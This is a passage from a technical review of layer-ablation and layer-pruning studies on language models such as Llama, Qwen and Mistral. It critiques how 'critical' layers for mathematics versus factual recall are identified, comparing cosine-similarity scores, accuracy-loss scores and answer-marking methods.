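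The exclusion is sensible, but it means a critical layer is now one whose removal ruins the answers and leaves the text intact, and "intact" needs a measure too. Perplexity would work for the blog's figures, since removing layer 0 or 1 raises it by thousands, while removing layer 13, 15 or 18 raises it by less than 3. Layer 31 is harder to classify because removing it roughly quadruples perplexity and leaves the model solving 2 percent of the problems. Whether it counts as critical depends on how much damage to ordinary text the definition allows.

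*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) measured incoherence directly by counting repeated four-token sequences in the output of models with one layer removed. All five authors also worked on the study by Nepal and colleagues. Removing layer 2 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct caused both repetition and a sharp fall in accuracy, but the text stayed largely intact near the other sharp falls in Qwen and Llama. This supports treating the two kinds of damage separately.

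Removing layer 24 of Mistral-7B-Instruct made its output much more repetitive without a matching loss of accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself. Incoherent text is therefore not a reliable sign that the model failed at the task, and a rule for excluding layers has to account for the text that came before the incoherent part.

Nepal and colleagues also don't state how large a drop must be for a layer to count as critical. One version of their abstract says that tasks like factual recall have no critical layers. The version on the NeurIPS conference site says only that the drops are smaller, and the paper's conclusion refers to a lack of "highly critical" layers. The milder wording is more accurate, since a removal that eliminates 30 percent of a model's correct answers has a considerable effect.

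With any cutoff between 30 and 60 percent, mathematics has critical layers and TriviaQA has none. But the number of critical layers for mathematics depends heavily on the cutoff. In the blog's full results for Llama, 19 of the 32 layers each reduce GSM8K accuracy by at least 30 percent when removed, and 7 reduce it by at least 60 percent. If the first two layers and the last one are excluded, these counts fall to 16 (half the network) and 4.

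Solution length may also explain part of the gap between the two tasks, since errors build up over the steps of a GSM8K solution, while a TriviaQA question needs only one fact. In a solution with five independent steps, accuracy falls by 60 to 80 percent if each step becomes 17 to 28 percent less reliable. A drop of 17 to 28 percent is within the range seen on TriviaQA. So removing a layer could do similar harm to each solution step and each recalled fact, and the layer would still look critical for mathematics and not for trivia. The scoring adds to the gap, since a TriviaQA response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it.

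This does not show that removing layer 23 harms mathematics and trivia equally, because real errors aren't independent and recalling a fact is a different kind of step from a subtraction. But ruling out length as the explanation would require a control task as long as the mathematics, or mathematics as short as the trivia.

### Reasoning or arithmetic?

Shrestha and colleagues ran something close to the second test. They gave the models 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not build up over a written solution. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused substantial drops in accuracy, at roughly the same depth as on GSM8K, so the length of the solutions can't fully explain the GSM8K drops. However, these sums test a fairly elementary ability, and Shrestha and colleagues suggest that a significant fraction of the mathematical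 errors come directly from bad arithmetic.

The sample answers in Nepal and colleagues' appendix fit this well. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The answer is 5. Without layer 23, Qwen uses the same method as before: find the pages per minute, divide 120 by that, and convert to hours. It correctly gets 0.4 pages per minute, but then divides 120 by 0.4 and gets 2,400 instead of 300, and converts 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 also chooses the right operations, but it gives 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

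In both examples, the plan stays intact but the calculation is wrong. Two examples are weak evidence, but if they are typical, "arithmetic-critical" would describe these layers better than "reasoning-critical".

Qwen's layer 23 may matter for more than arithmetic. When Shrestha and colleagues tested single-layer removal on programming problems, removing this layer sharply increased unbalanced parentheses. Like arithmetic, closing parentheses requires the model to handle symbols exactly. Summaries of news articles, where a slightly different word is usually just as good, were largely unaffected except where the text itself broke down. Perhaps the layer matters for exactness in general, which TriviaQA would not reveal because it hardly tests calculation or syntax.

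### The clustering analysis

Nepal and colleagues also tried to find out what the critical layers do to the hidden states. They joined 14 MATH500 problems and their solutions into one prompt, ran the model over it once, and recorded the state of every token after each layer. They then grouped tokens with similar states at each layer and compared these groups with those after the first layer.

Their measure of agreement is normalized mutual information, or NMI. For two ways C and D of grouping the same tokens,

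NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / [(H(C) + H(D)) / 2]

H is the entropy of a grouping, which is higher when the tokens are spread over more groups and more evenly. I is the mutual information, or how much a token's group in C reveals about its group in D. NMI is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones, and it falls quickly as groupings diverge. If eight tokens form a group of four numbers and a group of four nouns, swapping one number with one noun lowers NMI from 1 to 0.19.

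NMI declined steadily through the region of the critical layers on the mathematics prompt, but stayed largely constant on a prompt made of 20 TriviaQA questions and answers. The post-trained versions had the same profiles. Nepal and colleagues interpret the decline as tokens leaving syntactic groups and joining tokens that are less alike grammatically but may be more useful for the task. They present this interpretation as the beginning of an explanation and name the use of a single prompt as a limitation.

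Using only one prompt per task is a serious limitation because it doesn't show how much the curve would vary with other problems. The two prompts also differ in much more than whether they involve reasoning. The mathematics prompt contains many formulas and worked solutions, while the trivia prompt contains short answers, some of them strange. For example, the answer to a question about the last state to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition is "history of mining in utah".

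Nepal and colleagues justify the long prompt by arguing that a model reading many problems at once is under strong pressure to keep their contexts apart, which makes the test more demanding. But if tokens regroup according to which problem they belong to, NMI will fall even if the model solves nothing. The model also reads finished solutions, so the analysis doesn't capture it working one out.

A steady decline also doesn't pick out particular layers. Each value compares a layer with the first one, so it reflects all the regrouping up to that point. The contribution of layer 23 would be the change from layer 22 to layer 23, and a steady decline has many changes of similar size. A curve of that shape can't support the conclusion that the critical layers are "precisely" those with the largest transformation.

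### Does the ranking survive a different intervention?

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* applied the zeroing method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images and text and contains a 28-layer language model. To locate visual processing, the study swapped image information at a chosen layer between two images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects. If the model's answer changed, that layer was using the information. Simple recognition depended mostly on early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects involved early and middle layers.

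To test reasoning, the study skipped layers one at a time on GSM8K and MATH500. Most of the sensitivity was in the last third of the network, layers 19 to 27, which includes layer 23. This agrees only roughly with Nepal and colleagues' result for Qwen, because the study draws conclusions about thirds of the network, not single layers. It also limited answers to 128 tokens, too few for many MATH solutions, so a layer could look important for reasoning if removing it made the model's answers longer. The study notes that high sensitivity means a layer is necessary under this intervention, not that it is sufficient or solely responsible.

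*When Shallow Wins* got different results by adding random noise to the hidden state after each layer in turn. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of Qwen-2.5-7B with extra training in mathematics. The noise had a standard deviation one tenth that of the hidden state. Each layer's score was the fraction of the model's original accuracy lost when noise was added after that layer. Layers 6 to 9 and layer 13 had the highest scores, and layer 6 scored 0.34.

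| Study | Model | Intervention | Most damaging layers, apart from the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Zeroing | 23 |
| *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Zeroing | Within 19–27 |
| *When Shallow Wins* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Noise | 6–9 and 13 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroing | 15 and 18 |
| *When Less is More* | Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroing | 31, 13, 18 and 15 |

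The noise result is weak evidence against layer 23 because it comes from only 50 problems. If the model started near the 61 percent accuracy it had in the main experiment, a score of 0.34 means about 10 lost answers, which is close to the largest loss that chance might produce in any of the 28 layers. Layers 0, 18, 21 and 27 have negative scores, meaning that noise improved accuracy. The study suggests that the noise may counteract unhelpful processing, but random variation could also produce negative scores. The published formula replaces any negative score with zero, so these values must have come from a different calculation.

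Treating noise as a substitute for zeroing has a more basic problem. Zeroing layer 6 removes what that layer adds, whereas noise after layer 6 disturbs the whole residual stream, including what layers 0 to 5 added, and all the later layers receive the disturbed stream. A layer that added nothing would score exactly zero under zeroing but could still score high under noise, so the noise score is better understood as a measure of how fragile the computation is at that depth. *When Shallow Wins* describes the method's signal as coarse. Its other measure, the size of the hidden state, points to layers 20 to 28, and the study proposes that the middle layers do the critical work and the late layers refine it. The two measures may be tracking different things.

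Mean ablation is a closer alternative to zeroing, since it also acts on the component's own output. It keeps the average contribution and removes only the part that changes with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* explains, while zeroing removes both. If a layer adds roughly the same vector to every token and later layers depend on that vector, zeroing will make the layer look important for every task, including mathematics.

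The choice between replacing with zero and replacing with the average seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to small sets of individual units and compared the resulting drops on tests of grammar. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, including a Llama and a Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the units' average activity was almost zero, so the two methods were nearly the same. Whole layers may well behave differently, because Chen and colleagues found that every layer in their two Llama models enlarges the hidden state, and part of that growth could be a constant. Repeating the 240 removals with each layer's average output in place of zero would show whether layers 15, 18 and 23 matter for what they compute about a problem or for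 a constant they add to every token.

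## Scoring a layer by how much it changes its input

Nepal and colleagues had to test 240 altered models to find the layers that mattered in eight. Engineers who prune models want something faster, and many of them use cosine similarity. For a layer that receives the state x and passes on the state y, the usual score is

score = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

averaged over the tokens in the calibration set. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two states. A layer scores 0 if it leaves the state pointing the same way, about 0.015 if it turns the state by 10 degrees, and 1 if it turns it by a right angle. Only direction counts, so a layer that doubled the length of the state without turning it would also score 0, even though anything the later layers added would then be half as large by comparison.

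### How the score became popular

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call this score Block Influence. It takes little compute and seemed to work well. After they used it to remove 27 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, the model kept 86 percent of its average benchmark score, compared with 73 percent for the gradient-based pruning of Ma and colleagues without its usual retraining. The average includes some severe losses, such as a drop in the model's summarization score from 19.4 to 0.7. Men and colleagues also found a positive correlation between each layer's score and the model's perplexity after they removed that layer.

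Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, applied the idea to runs of consecutive layers. They reasoned that dropping a few layers should do little harm if each adds little to the residual stream. They also expected early layers to be harder to remove, because every later layer depends on their output. They find the run of layers across which the state changes direction least, delete it, and can then repair some of the damage with a little fine-tuning, which they call healing.

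Llama 2 70B could lose about half of its layers in this way before its accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Qwen models collapsed after losing about 20 percent of their layers. But Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K and HellaSwag with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the shallow layers probably store knowledge, while the deeper ones are important for "higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning".

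They also tested whether the deeper layers matter for writing long answers rather than for reasoning. When the model had to write out its thinking before answering MMLU questions, moderate pruning still did little harm. Nepal and colleagues lacked a control like this, with long answers on a test that is mostly about knowledge. The control is not very strong, though, because the unpruned model scored only about 43 percent this way, against 69 percent when it answered directly. Guessing gets 25 percent, so there was much less accuracy to lose. A flawed chain of thought can also end in the right letter, which is far less likely with a GSM8K answer.

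The conclusion about depth is also weak because Gromov and colleagues removed mostly deep layers, which turned the state least on the web text they used to measure the angles. The drop in GSM8K scores shows that some of the removed layers matter for GSM8K. To show that deep layers matter more for it than shallow ones, they would also have had to remove a similar number of shallow layers and compare the results.

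*What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored the attention part and the MLP of each layer separately and removed the ones that scored lowest. These are the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over eight multiple-choice and yes/no tests.

| Removed | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 |
| 8 attention parts | 69.8 |
| 8 MLPs | 53.4 |
| 8 whole layers | 58.6 |

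The attention result has held up in larger models. Llama 2 70B lost only 2.4 points and ran 48 percent faster with half of its attention parts removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses input-output similarity to choose which attention parts to remove.

The last two rows of the table show a stranger result. Removing eight MLPs did more damage than removing eight whole layers, even though each layer includes an MLP. Either the MLPs selected by score were a worse set to remove than the ones in those layers, or an attention part can do harm once its MLP is gone. Either way, removing a set of low-scoring components did a lot of damage.

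Some low scores also have little to do with what a model has learned. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a proposed explanation called the curse of depth, in which the hidden state of models that normalise as Llama and Qwen do can grow so large that deep layers hardly change it. In a later version of their study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), He and colleagues found the same redundancy in attention parts before any training. A model with random weights can't do arithmetic or recall facts, so its low scores must come from the architecture. Low scores in a trained model may partly come from the architecture too.

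### A layer can score near zero and still be essential

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that a low cosine score guarantees nothing about a layer's importance. For any set of distinct labelled examples and any score above zero, however small, someone can construct a transformer with these properties:

- It classifies every example correctly.
- One of its middle layers has exactly the chosen score, and every other layer scores higher.
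- Without that layer, it gets every example wrong.

Their simplest construction has three layers and a hidden state of only three numbers. The model answers A if the first number is larger than the second and B if it is smaller. It ignores the third number. The correct answer is A. With particular values filled in, the states are:

| Stage | Full model | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
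| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | – |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | A | B |

Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to that same number and subtracts 100 from the third. Layers 1 and 3 each score about 0.99 because they rotate the state by almost 90 degrees. Layer 2 scores about 0.00005. Pruning by this score would remove layer 2 first, and the model would then answer B.

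The construction depends on two conditions. First, a later layer amplifies a small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Layer 2 contributes only a 1, but layer 3 multiplies it, and without layer 2, layer 3 would have nothing to multiply. Second, some numbers in the hidden state have no effect on the answer. Layer 1 gets its high score entirely from the third number, which the model never uses, and that same large number makes layer 2's contribution look tiny.

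Both conditions are plausible in a real model. A hidden state has thousands of numbers and is used for every kind of text, so much of what a layer writes may be irrelevant to a particular arithmetic problem. Amplification may be less common deep in the network, since Csordás and colleagues found that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on one another. But the theorem only shows that such a model can exist. Experiments are needed to find out how often the score is misleading in trained models.

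### How well the score predicts lost accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers of each model, leaving 28, because those four are clearly important and could have produced a high correlation by themselves.

| Model | Correlation between cosine score and change in accuracy |
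|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 |
| Mistral | −0.23 |
| OLMo | −0.15 |

The correlations are negative, as expected, because a layer with a higher score should cause a larger fall in accuracy. But they are weak. Squaring them shows that a straight-line fit to the score accounts for 21 percent of the variation in accuracy in Pythia, 5 percent in Mistral and 2 percent in OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by each measure for every model and dataset, which gives 840 comparisons. The cosine score put the layer in the wrong position in 93.8 percent of them, slightly less often than the 96.4 percent expected from a random order. But exact agreement is a strict test when many layers have similar effects, and two runs of the same accuracy test might well swap neighbouring layers. The size of the errors is better evidence. In 53.6 percent of the comparisons, the score put the layer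 well away from its correct position, which they count as a substantial error.

The clearest case is OLMo's layer 16, which has a very low cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 percent across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Hinostroza and colleagues present layer 16 as an example of the snowball effect. This may be right, but a low score and a large loss don't establish it. The layer could instead add a small amount in a direction that the model's final step uses directly, with no amplification in between. Telling these apart would require removing the layer and tracking how the resulting difference in the hidden state grows through later layers.

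### A score with a meaningful zero

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring each layer by the accuracy lost when they remove it, adjusted for guessing:

score = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − chance, 0) / max(accuracy of the full model − chance, 0)

Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing gets 25 percent. The full model gets 85 percent, which is 60 points above chance. With one layer removed, it gets 40 percent, which is 15 points above chance. The layer's score is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75, meaning that the model lost three quarters of its above-chance accuracy when the layer was removed.

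If accuracy stayed at 85 percent, the score would be 0, and if it rose to 91 percent, the score would be −0.1. Accuracy at or below chance gives the maximum score of 1. On GSM8K, where guesses are almost never right, the score is the proportion of accuracy lost. The 60 to 80 percent drops that Nepal and colleagues found in mathematics would be scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

Zero has a meaning here that a bare ranking lacks: on this test, removing the layer makes no difference.

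The score still doesn't determine which layers are critical. Hinostroza and colleagues consider a layer relevant only if removing it "significantly degrades performance", which is no more precise than the "substantial" drop in Nepal and colleagues' definition.

The score also becomes unreliable when the full model is barely better than guessing. If the full model gets 27 percent on the four-option test and the altered one gets 26 percent, the layer scores 0.5 because of a single percentage point. Hinostroza and colleagues warn against using the score when the full model is below chance, but it is nearly as unreliable when the model is slightly above chance.

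### Importance that varies by task

Earlier, He and colleagues mapped the cosine score on several datasets, including web text, programming and mathematics. The maps look alike, and Hinostroza and colleagues report that He's group concluded from them that a layer's importance is largely independent of the task. But when Hinostroza and colleagues redrew the maps for Mistral and OLMo with the accuracy-based score, the same layer often had very different scores on different datasets.

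A score that ranks layers in nearly the same order for mathematics, code and web text can't identify the layers that matter specifically for mathematics. The maps are probably similar because the cosine score is insensitive to the task. They could also be similar because all the tasks use the same layers, but the accuracy results make that less likely.

Hinostroza and colleagues supported the visual comparison with a statistical test, which showed that the accuracy-based score varies more between datasets than the cosine score does in all three models. Some of that variation could be noise, because accuracy comes from a limited number of right and wrong answers, while the cosine score averages over very many tokens. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because they found that the scores in LLaMA-3-8B started to settle after about 500 examples.

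On the mathematics dataset MathInstruct, and on CodeAlpaca and two others, "accuracy" means only how often the model correctly predicts the last token of an example. When removing layer 14 lowered OLMo's accuracy on MathInstruct, the model had become worse at predicting the last token of worked examples, which is not quite the same as becoming worse at solving problems.

### Layers whose removal improves accuracy

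Some layers have negative scores. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25 percent but lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6 percent. Several other layers also had negative scores on MathInstruct in the full model, but those scores became neutral or positive after Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 23. Removing those other layers had apparently helped only because of how they interacted with layer 23, so layer 23's own negative score does not show that it is simply bad at mathematics.

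Removing layer 23 also lowered layer 31's importance score. Hinostroza and colleagues speculate that layer 31 had been correcting some of layer 23's errors. Layer 17's score rose from moderate to high after they removed some of the later layers.

These shifts have a large effect on accuracy. Removing the eight layers with the lowest initial scores left Mistral with 22 percent accuracy on MathInstruct. Removing eight layers one at a time, and recomputing the scores after each removal, left it with 44 percent. So the layers with the lowest initial scores are not necessarily the best ones to remove together.

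### The claim about reasoning, tested again

Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated the pruning experiment of Gromov and colleagues on LLaMA-3-8B. With cosine-based pruning they saw a similar pattern, in which MMLU accuracy was stable at first while accuracy on HellaSwag and especially GSM8K declined. They also tried choosing which layers to remove by how much accuracy the model lost without them on each task's training set. With 22 percent of the layers removed this way, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for the full model. GSM8K accuracy fell only a little with two layers removed.

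This is good evidence against the idea that reasoning tasks need every layer. Part of the early decline that Gromov and colleagues saw probably came from removing the wrong layers. But the new experiment changed the removal procedure as well as the score. Gromov and colleagues removed one continuous run of layers, while Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from anywhere in the network and recomputed the scores each time. When Hinostroza and colleagues used the cosine score with their procedure, performance on HellaSwag fell less abruptly, so some of the improvement came from the procedure.

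The result is also less convincing for mathematics than for HellaSwag, because two layers out of 32 is a small cut and GSM8K remained more sensitive than the other tests. Gromov and colleagues may still be right that mathematics tolerates less pruning than factual questions do, but their evidence doesn't show that the deep layers are the reason.

### What fine-tuning hides

Pruning by cosine similarity works well even though the measure is a poor guide, partly because fine-tuning afterwards masks bad choices. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of LLaMA-3-8B separately for each of eight tests, then fine-tuned the pruned models on the same tests' training data. The averages below are over the eight tests. The unpruned model, without fine-tuning, averaged 70.0 percent.

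| How they chose the layers | Before fine-tuning (percent) | After fine-tuning (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | 67.5 | 73.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5 | 72.6 |
| At random | 37.5 | 62.7 |

After fine-tuning, an 8-point gap between the two scores shrank to less than 1 point. The best stage of fine-tuning was chosen using test results, which probably inflates the results of all three methods a little. With half of the layers removed, the accuracy-based choice kept a clear lead even after fine-tuning.

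Gromov and colleagues had similarly found that, once they healed the model, deleting the deepest layers except the last worked nearly as well as choosing layers by measuring angles. Lu et al. (2026), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, reported that removing the final layers, then fine-tuning the last three remaining layers and the output step, beat more elaborate pruning methods on three Llama models. This is useful for engineers, but it means that researchers who want to know what each layer does can learn little from a pruned model's performance after retraining about whether the ranking was right.

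### Cost and the choice of examples

The accuracy-based score is slow to compute because it requires a separate run for each layer. Pruning a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with lost accuracy, about 32 times as long. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of the layers of LLaMA-3-70B would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end processors, depending on the dataset. That is feasible for a study of one model, but it makes repeating the runs with different examples harder.

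Repeated runs would be useful, because the choice of examples has a large effect. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B using several different calibration sets and tested each pruned model on the same eight tests:

| Calibration set | Average accuracy, lost-accuracy score (percent) |
|---|---|
| A mixture from all eight tests | 65.0 |
| ARC-Easy (simpler science questions) | 63.2 |
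| PIQA (everyday physical situations) | 56.3 |
| C4 (web text) | 50.2 |

The cosine score gave about 60 percent with every set tested. This stability helps someone who has to prune a model without knowing what it will be used for, and it made cosine similarity the better choice on web text. The score is stable because it is insensitive to the task, which also makes it unsuitable for locating reasoning.

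The results for individual tests do not divide clearly into reasoning and knowledge. Layers chosen with ARC-Easy left HellaSwag accuracy at 73.6 percent, slightly higher than the 71.5 percent from layers chosen with HellaSwag's own training examples. But no other test worked well for choosing layers for MMLU or for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Hinostroza and colleagues expected this for MMLU because it covers a lot of specialised knowledge. They had no firm explanation for BoolQ but suggest that its yes/no format may be part of the reason. If answer format can change which layers seem important, a difference between two tasks may not reflect a difference in reasoning.

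In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of choosing which layers to remove from three models of about 8 billion parameters. One aimed to keep perplexity low on web text, and the other to keep the model's preference for correct answers high on commonsense questions. Choosing by perplexity mostly removed a continuous stretch of middle-to-late layers, while choosing by commonsense answers removed layers scattered through the network.

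Kim and colleagues used the simplest search method to remove seven layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B, choosing the layers either by perplexity or by commonsense answers. Average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 10.3 to 21.0 when they chose by perplexity, and to 166.3 when they chose by commonsense answers. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 25.4 and 7,165. Layers that can be removed with little effect on choosing between answers may therefore be essential for predicting ordinary text. The abstract of a conference version, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, suggests that a universal ranking of layers may not exist. But Kim and colleagues changed the examples and the measure of success at the same time, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring.

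## How the way of marking answers changes the ranking

The latest version of *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, from January 2026, makes a cleaner comparison than Kim and colleagues do. It removes one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, gives each altered model the same MMLU questions, and varies only how the answers are obtained and marked.

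### Choosing an answer and writing one

Under likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. For each option on offer, a program reads off the probability that the model gives to each token in turn and adds up the logarithms:

score(option) = Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The study uses three protocols for marking answers. Two of them score the options and count the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. One of these compares the options themselves, typically just the letters A to D, and the other scores each answer's words as a continuation of the question. In the third protocol, the model generates text one token at a time, with each new token added to its input, and a program finds the answer in the result and checks it.

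A damaged model can pass a multiple-choice test and fail a written-answer test on the same question. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) damaged Qwen3-8B by setting half of its weights to zero, which leaves all the layers in place. They asked, "When were the Azores discovered?" The intact model correctly wrote "Around 1427". The damaged model wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong, but it still picked the right answer from four options.

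The first token of the correct answer had fallen to third place among the model's possible next tokens. Suppose "the" now has a probability of 30 percent and "Around", which begins the correct answer, has 10 percent, while the wrong options all begin with tokens below 1 percent. A model that always writes its most likely token will start with "the" and never get to 1427. In the multiple-choice version, "the 15th century" isn't an option, so the correct answer only has to be more likely than the three wrong ones.

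The marking rule also affects this result. The damaged model's answer, the 15th century, is vague but true, since the reference answer is 1427. The program marks it wrong because it searches the model's text for the reference answer and doesn't find it.

Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the intact model answered correctly both by choosing the answer and by writing it. For 28 percent of these questions (12 percent in English, 50 percent in Bengali), the damaged model could still choose the answer but could no longer write it. The answers are only a few words long, so the gap between choosing and writing doesn't depend on long answers. Some of the gap seems to come from answer style, because adding a single solved example to the prompt cut the loss in written accuracy in Arabic from 12.5 points to 1.

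### The same questions, different critical layers

On MMLU, under both versions of likelihood scoring, both models lost accuracy mainly when one of the first few layers was removed. Under generation, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The study presents these accuracies only as curves. It concludes that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the whole depth of the network. But the questions were the same under every scoring method, so a layer that matters only under generation may be needed to write the answer rather than to work it out.

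This is a problem for the study's broader claim that knowledge and retrieval rely on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. These are the largest drops that it states for several tests:

| Test | Marking | Model | Largest drop (points) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Likelihood | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30 | Early layers |
| KV Retrieval (looking up the value paired with a key) | Likelihood | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 80 | First few layers |
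| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Likelihood | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6 | Early layers, with some losses in the middle |
| GSM8K, one or four solved examples | Generation | Qwen3-8B | Over 50 | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |

The knowledge and retrieval tests used likelihood scoring, while GSM8K used generation, so the contrast between shallow and deep layers could come from the task, the scoring method, or both. MathQA tests mathematics with likelihood scoring, and performance on it depends far less on deeper layers than performance on GSM8K does. This is only moderate evidence that the scoring method contributes to the contrast, because a model that starts not far above guessing has little accuracy to lose.

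The missing combination is factual questions with written answers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, although they removed eight attention parts or eight MLPs at once (accuracy in percent):

| Test | Marking | Full model | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Likelihood | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
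| NQ-Open (short factual questions) | Generation | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Generation | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

These parts seem to matter for writing answers to both knowledge and reasoning questions. Without the attention parts, the model lost a quarter of its accuracy on both written tests, NQ-Open and GSM8K. Without the MLPs, it lost 93 percent of its accuracy on NQ-Open and all of it on GSM8K. Comparing only MMLU with GSM8K would instead suggest that these parts are essential for reasoning and nearly useless for knowledge.

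Marking can't explain every difference between tasks, though. Nepal and colleagues had their models write the answers to both the mathematics and the trivia questions, and removing a single layer still did much more damage in mathematics.

### GSM8K with and without thinking

Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long working before it answers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and from Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and off. Each prompt included eight solved GSM8K problems. Removing middle or deep layers caused sharp drops in all three cases, but the study describes Qwen3-8B in thinking mode as more robust than the other two.

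The layers that stood out in Qwen3-8B with shorter prompts include layer 6, which is early in a 36-layer model, although the study calls the group "mid-to-deep". They also include layer 23, which has the same number as the critical layer in Qwen-2.5-7B. That model has only 28 layers, so the two are at quite different relative depths.

Layer 35 is the last layer, so the model uses its output directly to predict the next token. Removing this layer may therefore spoil written answers in general, as removing the last layer seems to do in Llama-3.1-8B.

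The study also removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. Most removals made little difference, but removing certain heads, which the study calls "reasoning heads", lowered accuracy by about 60 points. Removing a head needed to write any coherent answer would have the same effect on GSM8K, and the study doesn't test these heads on a written task without reasoning.

The most important layers in LLaMA-3.1-8B differ between two of the study's experiments. With eight solved examples in the prompt, GSM8K accuracy was most sensitive to middle and deep layers. In a later experiment with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step working, sensitivity was greatest in shallow and middle layers, with drops of 60 points or more. If both results are accurate, this model's "reasoning layers" depend on the prompt as well as the task.

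### Does distillation spread the dependence?

The chain-of-thought experiment also included a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model. It started with higher accuracy and was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers, but it was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones. The study's introduction describes this as redistributing reasoning capacity "more evenly across depth", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a slight improvement in the deeper layers alone.

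Two further experiments add only a little support:

- The study removed single heads from three layers of the distilled model. The most damaging heads cost about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 0.8 points is about 11 of them, which could easily be chance when it is the worst result among many heads. There are no matching results for the original LLaMA, so these figures can't show what distillation changed.
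- The study took the matrix that combines the heads' outputs in each distilled layer and replaced it with the original model's version, one layer at a time. No replacement cost more than about 6 points. That fits the idea that the benefits of distillation are spread out, but it would also happen if distillation had barely changed these matrices.

Nepal and colleagues also tested the original Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-distilled version, and found the largest drops at the same layers in both. This finding is about which layers cause the largest drops, while the other is about how evenly the drops are divided across layers.

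A small calculation shows how both could be true. Let dₗ be the accuracy lost without layer l, and sₗ that layer's share of the total loss over all the layers. One way to measure how widely the losses are spread is

effective number of layers = 1 / Σ sₗ²

The effective number of layers equals 1 if a single layer accounts for all the loss, and the full number of layers if they all account for the same amount. Suppose that removing each layer of a four-layer model lowers the score by 10, 10, 60 and 20 points before distillation, and by 10, 10, 30 and 20 points afterwards. The order is unchanged and the third layer is still the peak, but the effective number of layers rises from 2.4 to 3.3. Both studies rely mainly on comparing curves, and neither reports a measure like this or a rank correlation between the original and distilled models.

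A flatter curve wouldn't show that the layers had taken on new roles, either. Distilled reasoning models often check their own work, and a model that corrects its errors will lose less accuracy when a layer is removed, even if every layer does the same job as before.

### Do small errors add up?

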